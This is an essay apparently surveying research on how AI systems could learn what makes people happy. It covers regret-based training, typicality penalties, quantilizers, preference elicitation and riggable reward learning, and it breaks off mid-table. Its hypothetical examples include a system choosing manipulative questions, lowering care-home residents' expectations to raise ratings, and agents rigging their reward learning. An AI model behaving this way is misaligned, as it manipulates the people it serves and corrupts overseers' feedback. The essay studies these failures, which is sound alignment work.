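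The training program looks for situations where the agent's regret is largest, and the agent learns to reduce it. Ordinary training can provably leave a wrong goal uncorrected. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and only 1% of training situations separate contentment from smiling. An agent that always pursues smiles loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best score may never correct it. If training instead brings the largest regret close to its minimum, the agent will do nearly as well as possible on the true goal in any mixture of the situations covered.

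In one test, a mouse had to find cheese that was usually in the top left corner of a maze. With ordinary training, the mouse learned to go to the corner unless the cheese was elsewhere in about 10% of the training mazes. The regret-based methods taught it to find the cheese when only 1% of the mazes had it elsewhere. The most advanced method, given the exact best score for each maze, performed well in all three games even when only one training maze in 100,000 distinguished the goals.

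The results were worse when the program had to estimate the best possible score. In a game with keys and chests, the more flexible regret-based method did worse than ordinary training because its estimates were biased. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) looks for better estimates.

Regret is a better guide to training than the lowest score. On the day of a funeral, nothing a companion robot does will make a widower happy. Training on the lowest scores would keep returning to that day, even if the robot were already doing everything it could. Its regret would then be zero, so training on regret would move on to situations where the robot could do better.

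Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the training reward is reliable in the situations that separate the true goal from the proxy. This is reasonable in a maze, where the program stores the location of the cheese, but no program can determine the correct score for a person with amnesia who feels content. Regret-based training could find such cases and train the system on them, but it couldn't supply the correct score.

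### Pleasure, life satisfaction and fulfilled desire

The rules also disagree about ordinary lives. Suppose a system is helping a retired bus driver who has long wanted to write a history of her town. It scores each plan from 0 to 10 for how much pleasure she would feel, how satisfied she would be with her life, and how far she would get what she wants on reflection:

| Plan | Pleasure | Satisfaction | Desire |
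|---|---|---|---|
| A: a drug that lifts her mood and makes her forget about the book | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| B: a sociable writing group, where she finishes half the book | 9 | 6 | 5 |
| C: a strict routine, in which she finishes it | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| D: help with a short memoir for her family | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| No help | 5 | 5 | 3 |

With equal weights, the sum of logarithms ranks plans in the same order as the product of their scores, so the table below uses the product.

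| Plan | Sum | Product | Lowest score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: mood drug | **22** | 200 | 2 | 4 |
| B: writing group | 20 | **270** | 5 | 4 |
| C: strict routine | 18 | 216 | **6** | 4 |
| D: family memoir | 20 | 256 | 4 | **2** |
| No help | 13 | 75 | 3 | 5 |

Each rule picks a different plan. Pareto efficiency rejects only "no help", which is worse than B, C or D on every reading. None of the rules would protect her friendships unless some reading counted them.

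The mood drug has the highest sum because its full marks on two readings outweigh the loss of the book. The sum of logarithms also lets high scores offset low ones to some extent, but it heavily penalises the drug's low score for desire. The worst-case rule ranks the strict routine first, though it scores only one point higher than the writing group on fulfilled desire and three points lower on pleasure. That seems a poor trade unless fulfilled desire is what makes her life go well.

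The choice of plan also depends on the reference point. If the system measures gains over "no help", the drug is no longer an acceptable bargain, because it leaves her worse off on desire. The product of the gains is 8 for the writing group, 3 for the strict routine and 9 for the memoir, so the bargaining rule switches from the writing group to the memoir. The worst-case rule now ranks those three plans equally, since each has a smallest gain of 1. The plain sum still ranks the drug first, because subtracting the same scores from every plan does not change their order.

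## Keeping the world close to conditions people already understand

A system uses the rules for combining readings, including worst-case scoring, to choose among whatever plans it has, even if one of them is to give a woman a drug that makes her forget the book she wanted to write. A different kind of conservatism limits the situations the system brings about. If people stay recognisably human and live in roughly familiar ways, their smiles, feelings and judgements should mostly keep occurring together, so the system will have fewer conflicts to resolve.

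### A reward for staying typical

Armstrong's remedy for a system that might replace people with robots, because all its examples were human, is a *feature-preserving reward*, which also scores a situation by how typical it is. One version is

R(e) + α log Q(e)

Here R(e) is the learned reward for situation e, Q(e) is the probability of that situation under training conditions, and α sets how much typicality counts. The logarithm is 0 when a situation is certain and falls without limit as the probability approaches zero, so the penalty is small for ordinary situations and very large for extremely unlikely ones.

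In this invented example, a care-home system can either look after its residents or replace them with robots that all pass for happy. With α set at 0.1, the penalty reverses the system's choice:

| Plan | R | Q | log Q | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look after the residents | 0.8 | 1 in 10 | −2.3 | 0.57 |
| Replace them with robots | 1 | 1 in a billion | −20.7 | −1.07 |

Armstrong's main formula instead multiplies log Q by the gap between the situation's reward and the highest reward in training. That version would not stop the robots, because they earn the highest reward, so the gap and the penalty are both zero. The sum, which he mentions as an alternative, avoids this problem.

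Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* describes a related idea, building caution into the concept itself. The simplest rule that separates smiling faces from other things might also cover tiny molecular smiley-faces, just as "odd number", learned from 3 and 19, also covers −1 and 9⁹⁹⁹. A concept that is conservative as well as simple would leave out things that differ from the examples in ways the simplest rule ignores.

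### Letting some features vary

Armstrong thinks the penalty is almost certainly too strict to use as it stands. If the date is one of the features, every situation after training has a probability of zero and an infinite penalty. He suggests capping the penalty, but then every later situation could reach the cap, and robots would get the same penalty as people.

The penalty also applies to unusual people. Suppose a care-home resident is 110, and only one resident in 10,000 is that old. Her presence lowers the care-home system's score by 0.92 points. Making her happy adds 1 point, so the system would gain almost as much by moving her out.

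One repair is to add more examples. If the training set includes robots, labelled as failures, the difference between robots and people enters the learned reward directly. The other is *permitted decorrelation*, in which designers name features that may go beyond their usual range or stop occurring together. Time is an obvious one to free. Armstrong also gives some less obvious cases:

- A medical system learns from typical healthy people, whose digestion and brain activity both work well. Its designers could let the two separate and tell the system to concentrate on brain activity. A patient who needs a feeding tube but is alert would then count as doing fairly well.
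- Cancer patients whose treatment succeeds recover and live longer, but they also complain about pain and pay more taxes. Designers could remove the last two from the features the system tries to increase.
- A self-driving taxi learns from recorded trips to the airport, in which passengers arrive alive, with their luggage, in yellow cars. Its designers could let it go faster than the recorded trips while preserving everything else. They would still have to check that it cares more about survival than about yellow paint, since the recordings give it no reason to.

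Armstrong warns that every feature the designers allow to vary adds another way for things to go wrong. For example, if they let facial expression vary so that the system accepts people with frozen faces, they also remove the penalty for freezing people's faces.

*Research projects* proposes that a system learn which side effects matter by watching what usually happens. People usually eat the sushi they order, and they rarely put precious vases on unsafe conveyor belts. A cleaning robot could therefore infer that it should leave the sushi on its belt but rescue the vase. Armstrong expects the first version to be far too conservative. For example, a surgical system so skilled that its patients felt little pain might hurt them afterwards to keep their pain at the usual level. The second stage of the project would try to reduce this caution without losing the protection.

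### Avoiding situations that make values ambiguous

A situation can be unprecedented without making anyone's values unclear. Armstrong's example is a world with spaceships and the same morality as now, which he calls "today's world—with lasers!" He would rather have a system avoid situations in which the features behind a strong preference no longer occur together.

Armstrong's main example in *By default, avoid ambiguous distant situations* is a people engineered to want servitude. Hardly anyone wants to be a slave, and much of the horror of slavery comes from forcing it on people who hate it. If these servants already existed, there would be no point in freeing them against their will. Deciding whether to change their desires, by force or by persuasion, would be much harder. Armstrong thinks we should avoid creating them and use robots that feel nothing instead.

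He therefore proposes an automatic penalty for situations in which a strong preference no longer comes with its usual connotations. A preference normally gets weaker as it loses its connotations, so without the penalty a system might find little in our values against such a world. The penalty applies "initially at least", and people can overrule it on reflection. Armstrong points out that sexuality has already become separated from its old connotations, and that people may well approve of this on reflection.

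Under this rule, people can leave some moral questions unanswered. For example, they don't have to decide whether a brain that loops forever through one blissful moment is happy if nobody builds one. A system could follow the rule by staying in situations where the natural extensions of its reward still agree. It would need to detect when they disagree, but it would not need a complete theory of welfare.

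One reader argued that the penalty follows from the way maximisers make mistakes. Suppose a robot can arrange a picnic, which it correctly scores at 7. It also considers a thousand untried mixtures of drugs and brain stimulation, each really worth 3, and its estimates for these are wrong by up to 6 points in either direction. Some mixtures will almost certainly score above 7, so the robot will choose one of them and produce an outcome worth only 3. Underestimating a mixture only means that the robot passes it over. Deducting 3 points from every untried option would keep the picnic in first place. The reader added that a system tracking its own uncertainty would not need a separate rule, and Armstrong agreed when someone asked him again four years later.

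Armstrong also discusses imperfect copies of human brains on computers, which might end death and most suffering but could alter people's personalities or lose their memories. Refusing to make the copies would avoid a hard question, but it could also mean giving up an enormous benefit.

### Quantilizers

Another way to stay near familiar conditions is to imitate what people typically do, with a bias towards good results. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) designed the *quantilizer* to do this, as MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains. A quantilizer starts with a base distribution, such as the probability that a human would take each action. It ranks the actions by expected score, keeps the top fraction q, and chooses among them at random in proportion to their original probabilities.

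If the base distribution gives an action probability D(a), a quantilizer takes it with probability at most D(a)/q. When q is 0.1, no action is more than ten times as likely as under the base distribution, so the expected harm is at most ten times as large. MIRI gives the example of a system that could reduce cancer rates by spreading another fatal illness. Humans almost never do this, so a quantilizer would be unlikely to do it.

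This limit applies to a single choice and gives much less protection over many choices. Suppose care workers sedate a restless resident on one day in ten, and those are the days with the fewest complaints. A quantilizer that favours days with fewer complaints, with q set to 0.1, would sedate her every day. Staff might have given any one of these doses, but no resident in the records was sedated every day for a month.

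In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) examined when the guarantee holds. The base distribution must be adequate on average in the respects the proxy leaves out, and there must be a limit on how much better an action can be than its proxy score suggests. The second condition matters when, for example, a carer's rare long talks with a grieving man do enough good to make up for many slightly neglectful evenings. A quantilizer that ranked evenings by smiles would exclude those with long talks and keep the neglectful ones. *When to use quantilization* calls such limits unrealistic in general, because an AI's actions could bring astronomical benefits or harms.

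Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks. In one, the proxy rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, and a system that maximised the proxy leaned over and fell. The quantilizers beat the maximisers on true performance in all three. The quantilizer with q at 0.01 was also substantially better at hopping than plain imitation of the human demonstrations, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation at driving a car up a hill and playing video pinball.

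Armstrong objects that q does not indicate when a system should be cautious. A quantilizer uses the same fraction whether it is fetching reading glasses or choosing a brain implant. *Embedded Agency* (2019) adds that lowering q seems to improve performance while the risk grows, until the system fails, possibly suddenly. Armstrong would instead make a system conservative when its reward splinters, and very conservative when it splinters badly.

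Language model research has partly tested caution that varies from case to case. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) had a model write up to 512 answers to each problem and used a reward model to pick the best. They trained a second network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. Its predictions were worse on unusual answers, so they subtracted a multiple of its error from each answer's score. The adjusted score has the same form as Armstrong's sum, with prediction error in place of improbability.

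On school mathematics problems, choosing answers by reward alone reached 79.3% accuracy but fell to 71.5% with 512 answers to choose from. With the penalty, accuracy peaked at 82.6% and ended at 81.1%. On harder reasoning problems from outside mathematics, reward alone ended at 1.7% and reward plus penalty at 11.0%. On these unfamiliar problems, ignoring the reward and choosing the most typical answer did better than either, at 22.1%.

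Yu and colleagues consider limits on the whole distribution of answers too conservative, because they can block better answers that are only slightly unusual. But weakening the limit is also risky, since *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that results depart further from the ideal as errors in the proxy grow and the penalty for leaving the original model shrinks. These experiments also had correct answers to check against, which a system responsible for someone's happiness would not have.

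### People who are already badly off

Keeping the world close to present conditions protects people from unforeseen losses, including the loss of features nobody thought to list. It is much less attractive to someone whose present life is miserable. If a fifth of the residents in every training example had chronic pain, a care home where nobody did would look abnormal, and the typicality penalty would count against curing everyone.

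The penalty can work differently if the system applies it to each person separately. With the same figures, log Q is −1.6 for a resident in pain and −0.2 for one without, so curing a resident's pain makes her more typical. But the system would also favour making a deaf resident hear or a shy one outgoing, whether or not they want it. The approach also fails when most people suffer, as with aching joints in a home for the very old. It is better to use permitted decorrelation and let pain fall as far as it can. Designers can do this without settling what happiness is, but they do have to judge that the pain is bad, which they can't infer from typicality alone.

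Caution may also rule out gains that have no precedent. No society has ended chronic pain, so a system that avoided everything unfamiliar would not try to. Armstrong's distinction between distant and ambiguous situations is a good answer to this problem. The main readings of welfare agree about ending chronic pain, because a woman freed from it would usually feel better, be more satisfied with her life and have more of what she wants. The system would have reason to hesitate over a treatment that changed her personality or stopped her feeling any pain, since pain also warns of injury.

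The remaining treatments have effects that really are ambiguous. Armstrong proposes the penalty "initially at least", which makes it a reason to investigate before acting, and people could be consulted in the meantime. But waiting still prolongs the suffering of a man in agony. The argument that underestimates only lead to missed opportunities assumes a tolerable familiar option, like the picnic, which he doesn't have.

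The most general objection is that conditions aren't better just because they are the current ones. Bostrom and Ord's *The Reversal Test* (2006) offers a way to detect bias towards the status quo. LessWrong's entry on the *reversal test* applies it to lifespan. People who think longer lives would be bad should either welcome shorter ones or give a good reason to believe that the present length is best. Bostrom and Ord accept that people can sometimes give such a reason. Anyone who objects to raising average happiness from 7 to 8 would have to say why 7 is better than both 6 and 8.

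One reason to keep the world close to its present state is that this state contains evidence about what people want. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) describes a method by Shah and colleagues that uses this evidence. If a room contains intact vases, people have presumably taken care not to break them, so a robot should be careful too. But present conditions also reflect what people have been unable to change. Chronic pain, for example, persists because medicine cannot always cure it.

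A stronger answer is that caution only requires the present to be the state people understand best, not the best state possible. A system has equally good reason to be wary of unfamiliar changes in either direction, so the reversal test does not expose a bias. The case for caution therefore weakens as people learn more, and it gives no reason to let a familiar kind of suffering continue when a well-understood cure exists.

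Armstrong gave a related answer to a reader who feared that his rule would lock in the status quo and allow only changes that made nobody worse off. He said it would lock in people's present values rather than the present state of the world, and that a system could then pursue overall gains even if some particular values lost out. The objection about lock-in then applies to those values. *Position* (2026) argues that an AI aligned with present preferences can reinforce bad social arrangements. For example, people reasonably prefer not to trust strangers where doing so is dangerous, and an assistant that serves this preference helps keep trust low.

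In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) modelled assistants that pull users towards a record of their past values. When conditions changed, a strong fixed pull could stop people's values from adapting in time. The model defines people's benefit as the fit between their values and current conditions, so failing to adapt is a loss by definition. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that resisting a social change can be morally necessary. Armstrong aimed to capture one person's values at one time, and he treats how far to let them change afterwards as a separate choice.

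## Asking people what their happiness means in a new situation

A system can ask people about an ambiguous situation before going any further. Armstrong suggests that it look for interpretations that fit the training labels well but are hard to satisfy together, then ask the question that best distinguishes between them.

Not every ambiguity calls for a question. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, give a rule for deciding what to do:

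- Act if at least one option is acceptable on every preference the person might have.
- Ask if the system could satisfy each possible preference separately, but no option is acceptable on all of them.
- Suggest changing the requirements if no option meets them. If a woman wants a flat that is cheap, central and quiet, and no such flat exists, asking more about her tastes will not produce one.

They tested language models on 4,320 problems, such as scheduling meetings and choosing apartments, for which a program could calculate the right response. GPT-6 Astra chose the right kind of response 92.6% of the time. Of its 321 errors, 303 were on problems where it could simply have acted.

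The instructions seem to have caused many of these errors. On another set of problems, Astra got both members of a matched pair right 77% of the time, but 98% of the time when the prompt stated what each response had to contain. The problems specified every preference a person might have, which nobody can do for happiness.

### Choosing between two questions

When features conflict, as with the smiling face marked SAD in HappyFaces, a system can use a person's answer to decide later cases of the same kind. But if it cannot tell whether a man in a carnival mask is happy, a label for his photograph would help it with few other cases.

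Some conflicting cases are more informative than others. Suppose a system has four equally likely readings of a life going well, and can ask about one of two people:

- **The cheerful man** takes a drug that keeps him in high spirits, although he has achieved nothing he wanted and thinks his life is going badly.
- **The novelist** is delighted and satisfied with her life because she believes thousands of strangers bought her book. In fact, her brother bought every copy.

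The table shows whether each reading implies that the person's life is going well.

| Reading | Cheerful man | Novelist |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasure | Yes | Yes |
| Life satisfaction | No | Yes |
| Fulfilled desire | No | No |
| Achievement | No | No |
| Average number of readings left | 2.5 | 2 |
| Expected information | 0.81 bits | 1 bit |

Asking about the cheerful man leaves one reading if the answer is "yes" and three if it is "no", an average of ¼ × 1 + ¾ × 3 = 2.5. Asking about the novelist leaves two readings whatever the answer. The expected information from a question is −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each answer, and it is highest when the answers are equally likely.

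Asking about the novelist is therefore the better way to narrow the readings. But if the system only has to decide whether to offer someone the drug, it should ask about the cheerful man, because either answer would settle that decision. A "yes" about the novelist would leave both pleasure and life satisfaction as possible readings, and they lead to different decisions about the drug. This is why Armstrong's suggestion refers to readings that are hard to satisfy together.

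If each question halved the list of possible readings, ten answers could pick out one from 1,024. Ten is far fewer than the number of labels in Yudkowsky's calculation, but it is enough only if the list includes the right reading and people answer reliably. If people answer wrongly one time in ten, each answer provides only about half a bit of information, even when the question divides the readings equally.

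A system can also ask too narrowly. According to *An Interactive Evolutionary Multiobjective Optimization Algorithm Based on Interpretable Active Preference Learning* (2026), a system that always asks about the current best option can get stuck on one that is only better than its close neighbours. A robot that kept asking a man to compare slightly different card evenings might never discover that he would rather join a choir.

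### Unexpressed and undefined preferences

A man who hates surprise parties may never have said so, but he can tell a robot that asks. The same man may have no view on whether a computer copy of his brain could be happy on his behalf. He might still answer if asked, but the robot would be wrong to treat his answer as a preference he already had.

Much of the research on questioning people concerns preferences they already have. *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025) describes two earlier methods. In GATE, a model works out what a user wants through open-ended conversation, and STaR-GATE teaches models to ask clarifying questions.

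Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, argue that people often need to learn something before they can form a preference. They asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater they might buy. Participants could state a preference, or ask for examples or a technical explanation. All 25 asked for help with at least one feature. They stated a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after reading an explanation.

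Saracay and colleagues also tested five language models as shopping assistants for simulated customers who needed this kind of help. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3% of the time when it received all the customer's preferences at the start. When it had to draw them out over five turns, the customer ended up with the right item only 27.6% of the time. No model exceeded 56% for any type of product in these conversations.

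Examples and explanations could help people think about happiness too. Someone asked about a drug that dulls painful memories might need to hear from people who have taken it. But each simulated customer had a target item from the start, so there was always a right answer to find. The study with real people counted any written preference as a success, without checking whether it lasted. People may not have a settled view about brain copies, so neither result shows that explanations can reveal one.

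### The AI chief executive and the teddy bears

Armstrong's *Beyond the human training distribution* describes a case as unfamiliar to people as it is to the machine. A company trains an AI chief executive on good and bad business decisions so that it will raise the share price. The AI switches the company to making semi-sentient teddy bears, grown partly from cloned human brain tissue, and hands out prototypes at the shareholders' meeting. The public reacts badly, the government bans further production and the company closes. As the AI had planned from the start, this leaves the shareholders with the only such bears, which bring them prestige, listen supportively and make them more popular online.

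The AI has found a way to benefit shareholders while sending the share price to zero. Armstrong calls this unexpected but not a moral surprise, because people can try to compare the value of the bears with the lost value of the shares. It is harder to judge whether creating the bears was right. He is uneasy about the brain tissue, but notes that people already have relationships with their pets, which are less sentient. He would want to know more about the bears' suffering and preferences, and could decide either way.

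If the AI had asked its designers beforehand, those who thought first of pets might have approved, while those who thought first of servants might not have. The answer might also depend on the first comparison that comes to mind when a system with a happiness goal asks whether a contented bear counts towards the total.

Armstrong still thinks people handle such cases tolerably well. They rarely conclude, for example, that the moral thing to do is hack the stock ticker. Their answers could help a system discard absurd readings, even if they don't show which of the sensible ones is right. On AXRP, he says people have pieces of values that cover various real and imagined situations, and that huge contradictions appear between these pieces when someone tries to formalise them.

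### How well people answer

Questions about happiness often require people to predict their feelings. In *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life*, Moeck, Grewal and colleagues (2026) followed 209 adults for a week. Each evening, participants predicted how they would feel the next day on scales from 0 to 100. During the day, they received up to nine phone prompts to report how they felt at that moment.

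On average, participants overestimated their pleasant feelings by only about three points, but they predicted better and worse days less precisely. When they expected to feel 10 points better than usual, they felt about 2.6 points better. They also tended to overestimate excitement and enthusiasm but not calm, so a system that relied on such forecasts might choose exciting plans too often.

*Discrete and dimensional approaches to affective forecasting errors* notes that some studies find people underestimate their future feelings, while others find they predict them accurately. *Using emotion to guide decisions* explains that when people do overestimate, they tend to focus on the central part of an event and forget the rest. They imagine the sunset on a beach holiday but not the sunburn or the sandy clothes. They also fail to anticipate how quickly they will get used to things.

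People predict their feelings about an event more accurately than their feelings in general. A system would therefore get better forecasts by asking a woman how she would feel about a new house than by asking how happy she would be living there. But the first question is less useful if the goal is her welfare, because she might be delighted with the house whenever it comes to mind but rarely think about it.

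Wording can also change an answer. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examines ratings collected for research on training language models. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. Another rated one request to sabotage a nuclear reactor 100 for harmfulness and a similar request 0. Across three pairs of requests that differed only in wording, 16.7% of people's paired ratings were more than 30 points apart.

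Three pairs are too few to show how common this is, and they concern harm rather than happiness. The checks are still useful, because a system could repeat a question in different words on different days and treat large changes in the answers as a sign that the person has no settled preference. But consistent answers would not show that the system had understood them, since the grandmother and the father could each answer consistently while disagreeing about what "happy" means.

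Asking people to confirm their answers may not help much. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people choose the better of two AI responses and then explain their choice. On four trials each, the explanation page showed the response they had rejected, presented as their choice. They didn't report the swap in 91% of these 200 trials, and some gave reasons for preferring the response they had rejected.

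These participants had no strong stake in the texts and could no longer see both responses. In earlier experiments on moral and political attitudes, people noticed between a third and a half of the swaps. People would presumably notice more often if a system misreported whether they wanted brain surgery. But a care home should still be wary of a system that summarises a resident's wishes and treats her nod as proof that the summary is right.

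### Asking before, during or after a change

A drug, implant or enhancement can change a person's answer about what happiness means to them, as well as their life. Suppose a lonely man could have an implant that removed his need for company. Beforehand, he might say that he wants friends and does not want to stop wanting them. Afterwards, he might be content alone and have no regrets.

The philosopher L.A. Paul argues that people cannot properly imagine certain experiences, such as becoming a parent, until they have had them. These experiences also change people's core preferences, so even someone who imagines one vividly might judge it by the wrong standards. If Paul is right, the man's answer before the operation is a poor guide to how he will value his life after it.

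Mathony and Messerli (2022), in *Transformative Experiences, Cognitive Modelling and Affective Forecasting*, tested part of this argument by comparing studies of transformative events, such as serious illness, with studies of ordinary ones, such as football games. People mispredicted their happiness in both cases, but no more so for the transformative events.

This result gives some reason to take the man's forecast seriously. But many people have lived with serious illness and can describe it, while perhaps nobody has tried the implant. Predicting his happiness is also only part of his problem. He might correctly forecast that he would rate his life 8 out of 10 after the operation, and still object to becoming someone who is satisfied without friends.

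If asked during the change, he might make contradictory requests, like the woman with the thalamic electrode. His answers afterwards would favour whatever the implant has made him want. One reader of the teddy-bear story suggested that people could judge the new reality by interacting with it. But the bears manage their owners' social media and are excellent company, so the owners' approval might partly result from the bears' influence.

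If the man gives the same answer all three times, a system has good evidence of what he wants. If his answers differ, a reversible trial would help, because he could compare both conditions after the effects had worn off. If the change is permanent, his earlier answer has the advantage that the implant did not produce it. That is a good reason for a system not to operate against his wishes, though it does not show that he would be worse off.

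### Concepts that nobody can picture

In HappyFaces, one labelled picture can show which concept the designers meant. One of Armstrong's readers doubts that this would work for a far more advanced AI, whose model of the world might contain concepts too complicated for people to recognise. If two such concepts diverged, the AI could not just show its designers a picture and ask which one they meant.

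The reader considers a simple monitor that would stop the AI whenever its goal became unclear and print out its network's activity. Programmers would then work out what that activity represented and assign a score. The reader finds this unrealistic, mainly because the tools for interpreting networks probably won't be reliable or detailed enough.

People explain difficult ideas by choosing words that suit what the listener already understands. An AI could do the same if it wanted to learn what its supervisor meant. But the reader points out that "ask when unsure" is also a learned goal, which could fail in unfamiliar cases. The supervisor might be drunk, confused or dead, or the AI might ask a leading question. If people's only protection from the AI's mistakes is its motivation to ask, they have none when that motivation fails. The reader reports that Armstrong had a great answer to the general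 problem but could not make it public yet.

An AI might discover two kinds of contentment that people have never distinguished. It would have to explain the difference before people could say which kind matters, and they could not easily check the explanation.

### When choosing the question chooses the goal

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that eliciting a preference is itself an intervention in how it forms. Armstrong describes how this could let a system choose its own goal. Suppose a care-home system is considering a drug that reduces worry but also dulls other feelings. It could ask residents one of two questions:

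| Question | Predicted answer | Resulting goal | Best score the system expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Would you like to worry less?" | Yes | Keep residents calm | 9 |
| "Would you like a drug that dulls your feelings?" | No | Keep residents alert and engaged | 5 |

A system trying to get the highest score would ask about worry. The system would then have chosen the goal itself, even though the residents approved it. Armstrong describes this as coming close to a system rigging its own learning process.

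The system can predict the residents' answers without doing harm if every fair way of asking would lead to the same goal. If different wordings would lead to different goals, the system has learned that the residents' preference is unsettled, and it could keep both readings instead of asking the more convenient question. The danger is that the system treats each answer as a new label, regardless of how it obtained that answer.

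Armstrong's remedy is to give the system examples of questions and answers, some of which people have labelled manipulative. The system would then prefer questions that resemble the acceptable ones. In the care home, people could label both questions manipulative because each mentions only one effect of the drug. The system could also propose new examples, but it would have to avoid manipulating the people labelling them. The method therefore partly relies on the distinction it is meant to teach.

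As the system became more capable, it might learn to get any answer it wanted with questions that all passed this test. For example, it could describe both effects of the drug accurately but ask residents after a sleepless night. It could also steer the labels by predicting which examples would lead people to label that tactic acceptable. Armstrong thinks people would then have nothing left to teach it, because it would already know any lesson they could give, or know that it could have obtained the opposite one. It would have to complete the definition of its goal by its own judgement. He suggests adding an extra layer of caution at that point, and warns that a system that merely modelled human caution would probably not be cautious enough.

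An interviewer can influence people's answers without planning to. *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents* (2026) uses simulations to study how language models' differing preferences for information shape what they learn. If one interviewer kept asking a widow about her health and another kept asking about her marriage, they could form different ideas of what would make her happy.

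A system could avoid some leading questions by inferring people's values from ordinary conversation. *AI and My Values* (2026) compared two charts of each participant's values, one inferred by a language model from their chats and one based on a standard survey. The charts correlated moderately, at about 0.58. When participants compared them without knowing which was which, 75% thought the survey chart represented them better. The model did worse on values they had never discussed. One participant thought it did best on the questions he had found most ambiguous, and another said their survey answers might be more opinionated, like the AI's, if they took it again. The model's answers may have reflected something these people had missed, or may have given them opinions they did not have before.

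In *Value generalisation 2*, Armstrong expects that a system still worse than people at extending values would ask for help when human answers are most useful. It would also keep people informed enough to answer properly, because human control would improve its decisions. The system would lose this incentive if it no longer needed the answers, so he would also make keeping people informed and in control one of its values from the start. The system would then have to work out what "in control" means when it can predict everything people will say.

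## When the pursuit of happiness changes what people mean by it

A system that learns about happiness from people's answers can also change the people who answer. Changing what someone expects or admires affects all their later answers, whereas choosing a convenient question affects only one. This can create a feedback loop in which the system promotes some measure of happiness, people get used to the life it gives them, and their reports and ideals shift to fit that life. The next round of data then seems to confirm that the measure was correct.

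### A cheaper way to raise ratings

Suppose the residents of a care home rate their happiness by comparing their lives with what they expect:

rating = 5 + quality of life − expectation

Quality of life and expectations both start at 6, so the rating starts at 5. The system that runs the home has 12 hours of staff time. It needs 6 hours to raise quality of life by a point, through better food and more outings, but only 3 hours to lower expectations by a point, by talking about worse homes and never mentioning outings. The system can therefore raise quality of life to 8 or lower expectations to 2.

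Lower expectations take effect only in the second period. Residents also get used to a better life, so if the system improves their lives, their expectations rise to 7 in that period.

| Policy | Period 1 | Period 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improve residents' lives | 5 + 8 − 6 = 7 | 5 + 8 − 7 = 6 | 13 |
| Lower their expectations | 5 + 6 − 6 = 5 | 5 + 6 − 2 = 9 | 14 |

A system that maximises the total will lower the residents' expectations, even though this doesn't change their lives. If it then collects new labels, a day with a quality of 4 will get the rating of 7 that initially required a quality of 8. The system could cut the food budget and use the residents' own ratings to justify it.

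These residents may still mean the same thing by "happy" and simply be easier to please. Their concept would change if they came to believe that happiness was nothing more than having no complaints. The loop can produce either change, and ratings alone do not show which has happened.

### Learning that a system can rig

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, study systems that learn a reward function while they are already pursuing it. Let h be the full history of what a system does and observes, and let P(R | h) be the probability that it assigns to reward function R after that history. The learning process is *unriggable* if the average reward function it expects to learn,

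Σₕ P(h | π) Σ_R P(R | h) R,

is the same for every policy π. Otherwise it is *riggable*, and the system can steer its learning towards a reward that is easier to earn.

A stricter condition is that the learning process is *uninfluenceable*. The right reward then depends only on facts about the environment, μ, and the system's actions can reveal those facts but not alter them:

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) P(μ | h)

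Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes can be influenced. For example, a coin toss decides whether a chess program will play white or black, and the program will earn a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can arrange to earn the reward if its opponent wins instead. The reward is still equally likely to depend on a white win or a black win, so the process is unriggable. The program will make the switch anyway, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

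The main example in the paper is a child who chooses a career by asking a parent. The experimenters turned this into a small grid on which an agent can collect money, worth 10 points if the right career is banking, or a stethoscope, worth 1 point if the right career is medicine. The agent loses 0.1 points with each step. It gives the two careers equal weight until it asks a parent, then accepts the first parent's answer as final. The experimenters treated the mother's answer as correct and compared this agent with a "counterfactual" agent that always went by what she would say.

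| What the parents would say | What the standard agent does | Score it expects | True score | Counterfactual agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Either answer from each, with equal chances | Asks the father, who is nearer, and obeys | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

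In the top two rows, the agent knows the answers in advance and the process is riggable. It walks across the grid to hear "banker" from its mother, although going straight to the money would score higher for either career. When both parents would say "doctor", it avoids asking. In the bottom row, the process is unriggable, but the agent can still influence what it learns by choosing whom to ask.

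The care home's learning process is also riggable, because the system can change the standards behind the ratings it will learn from. Armstrong and colleagues suggest having an agent learn from what would have happened if nobody had switched it on. For example, an agent told to follow whatever instruction an envelope will contain in an hour can write the instruction itself, but it gains nothing by tampering if it is told to follow what the envelope would have contained without it. The care-home system could similarly use the expectations that residents would have had without it.

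This remedy requires designers to decide a lot in advance, including what counts as a resident's expectation. It also conflicts with wanting to correct a system later, since a process that people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable.

### Whose values should count

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) ask which values a system should serve when a person's values change. They write θ for a person's state of mind, including preferences, beliefs and emotions, and R_θ for the scores a person in that state would give. A system adds up these scores over time, so its designers must decide which θ to use at each moment.

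The table applies their eight candidate standards to the care home, assuming that expectations would stay at 6 without the system. It compares the totals for improving lives with those for lowering expectations.

| Standard | Values that supply the scores | Choice in the care home | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
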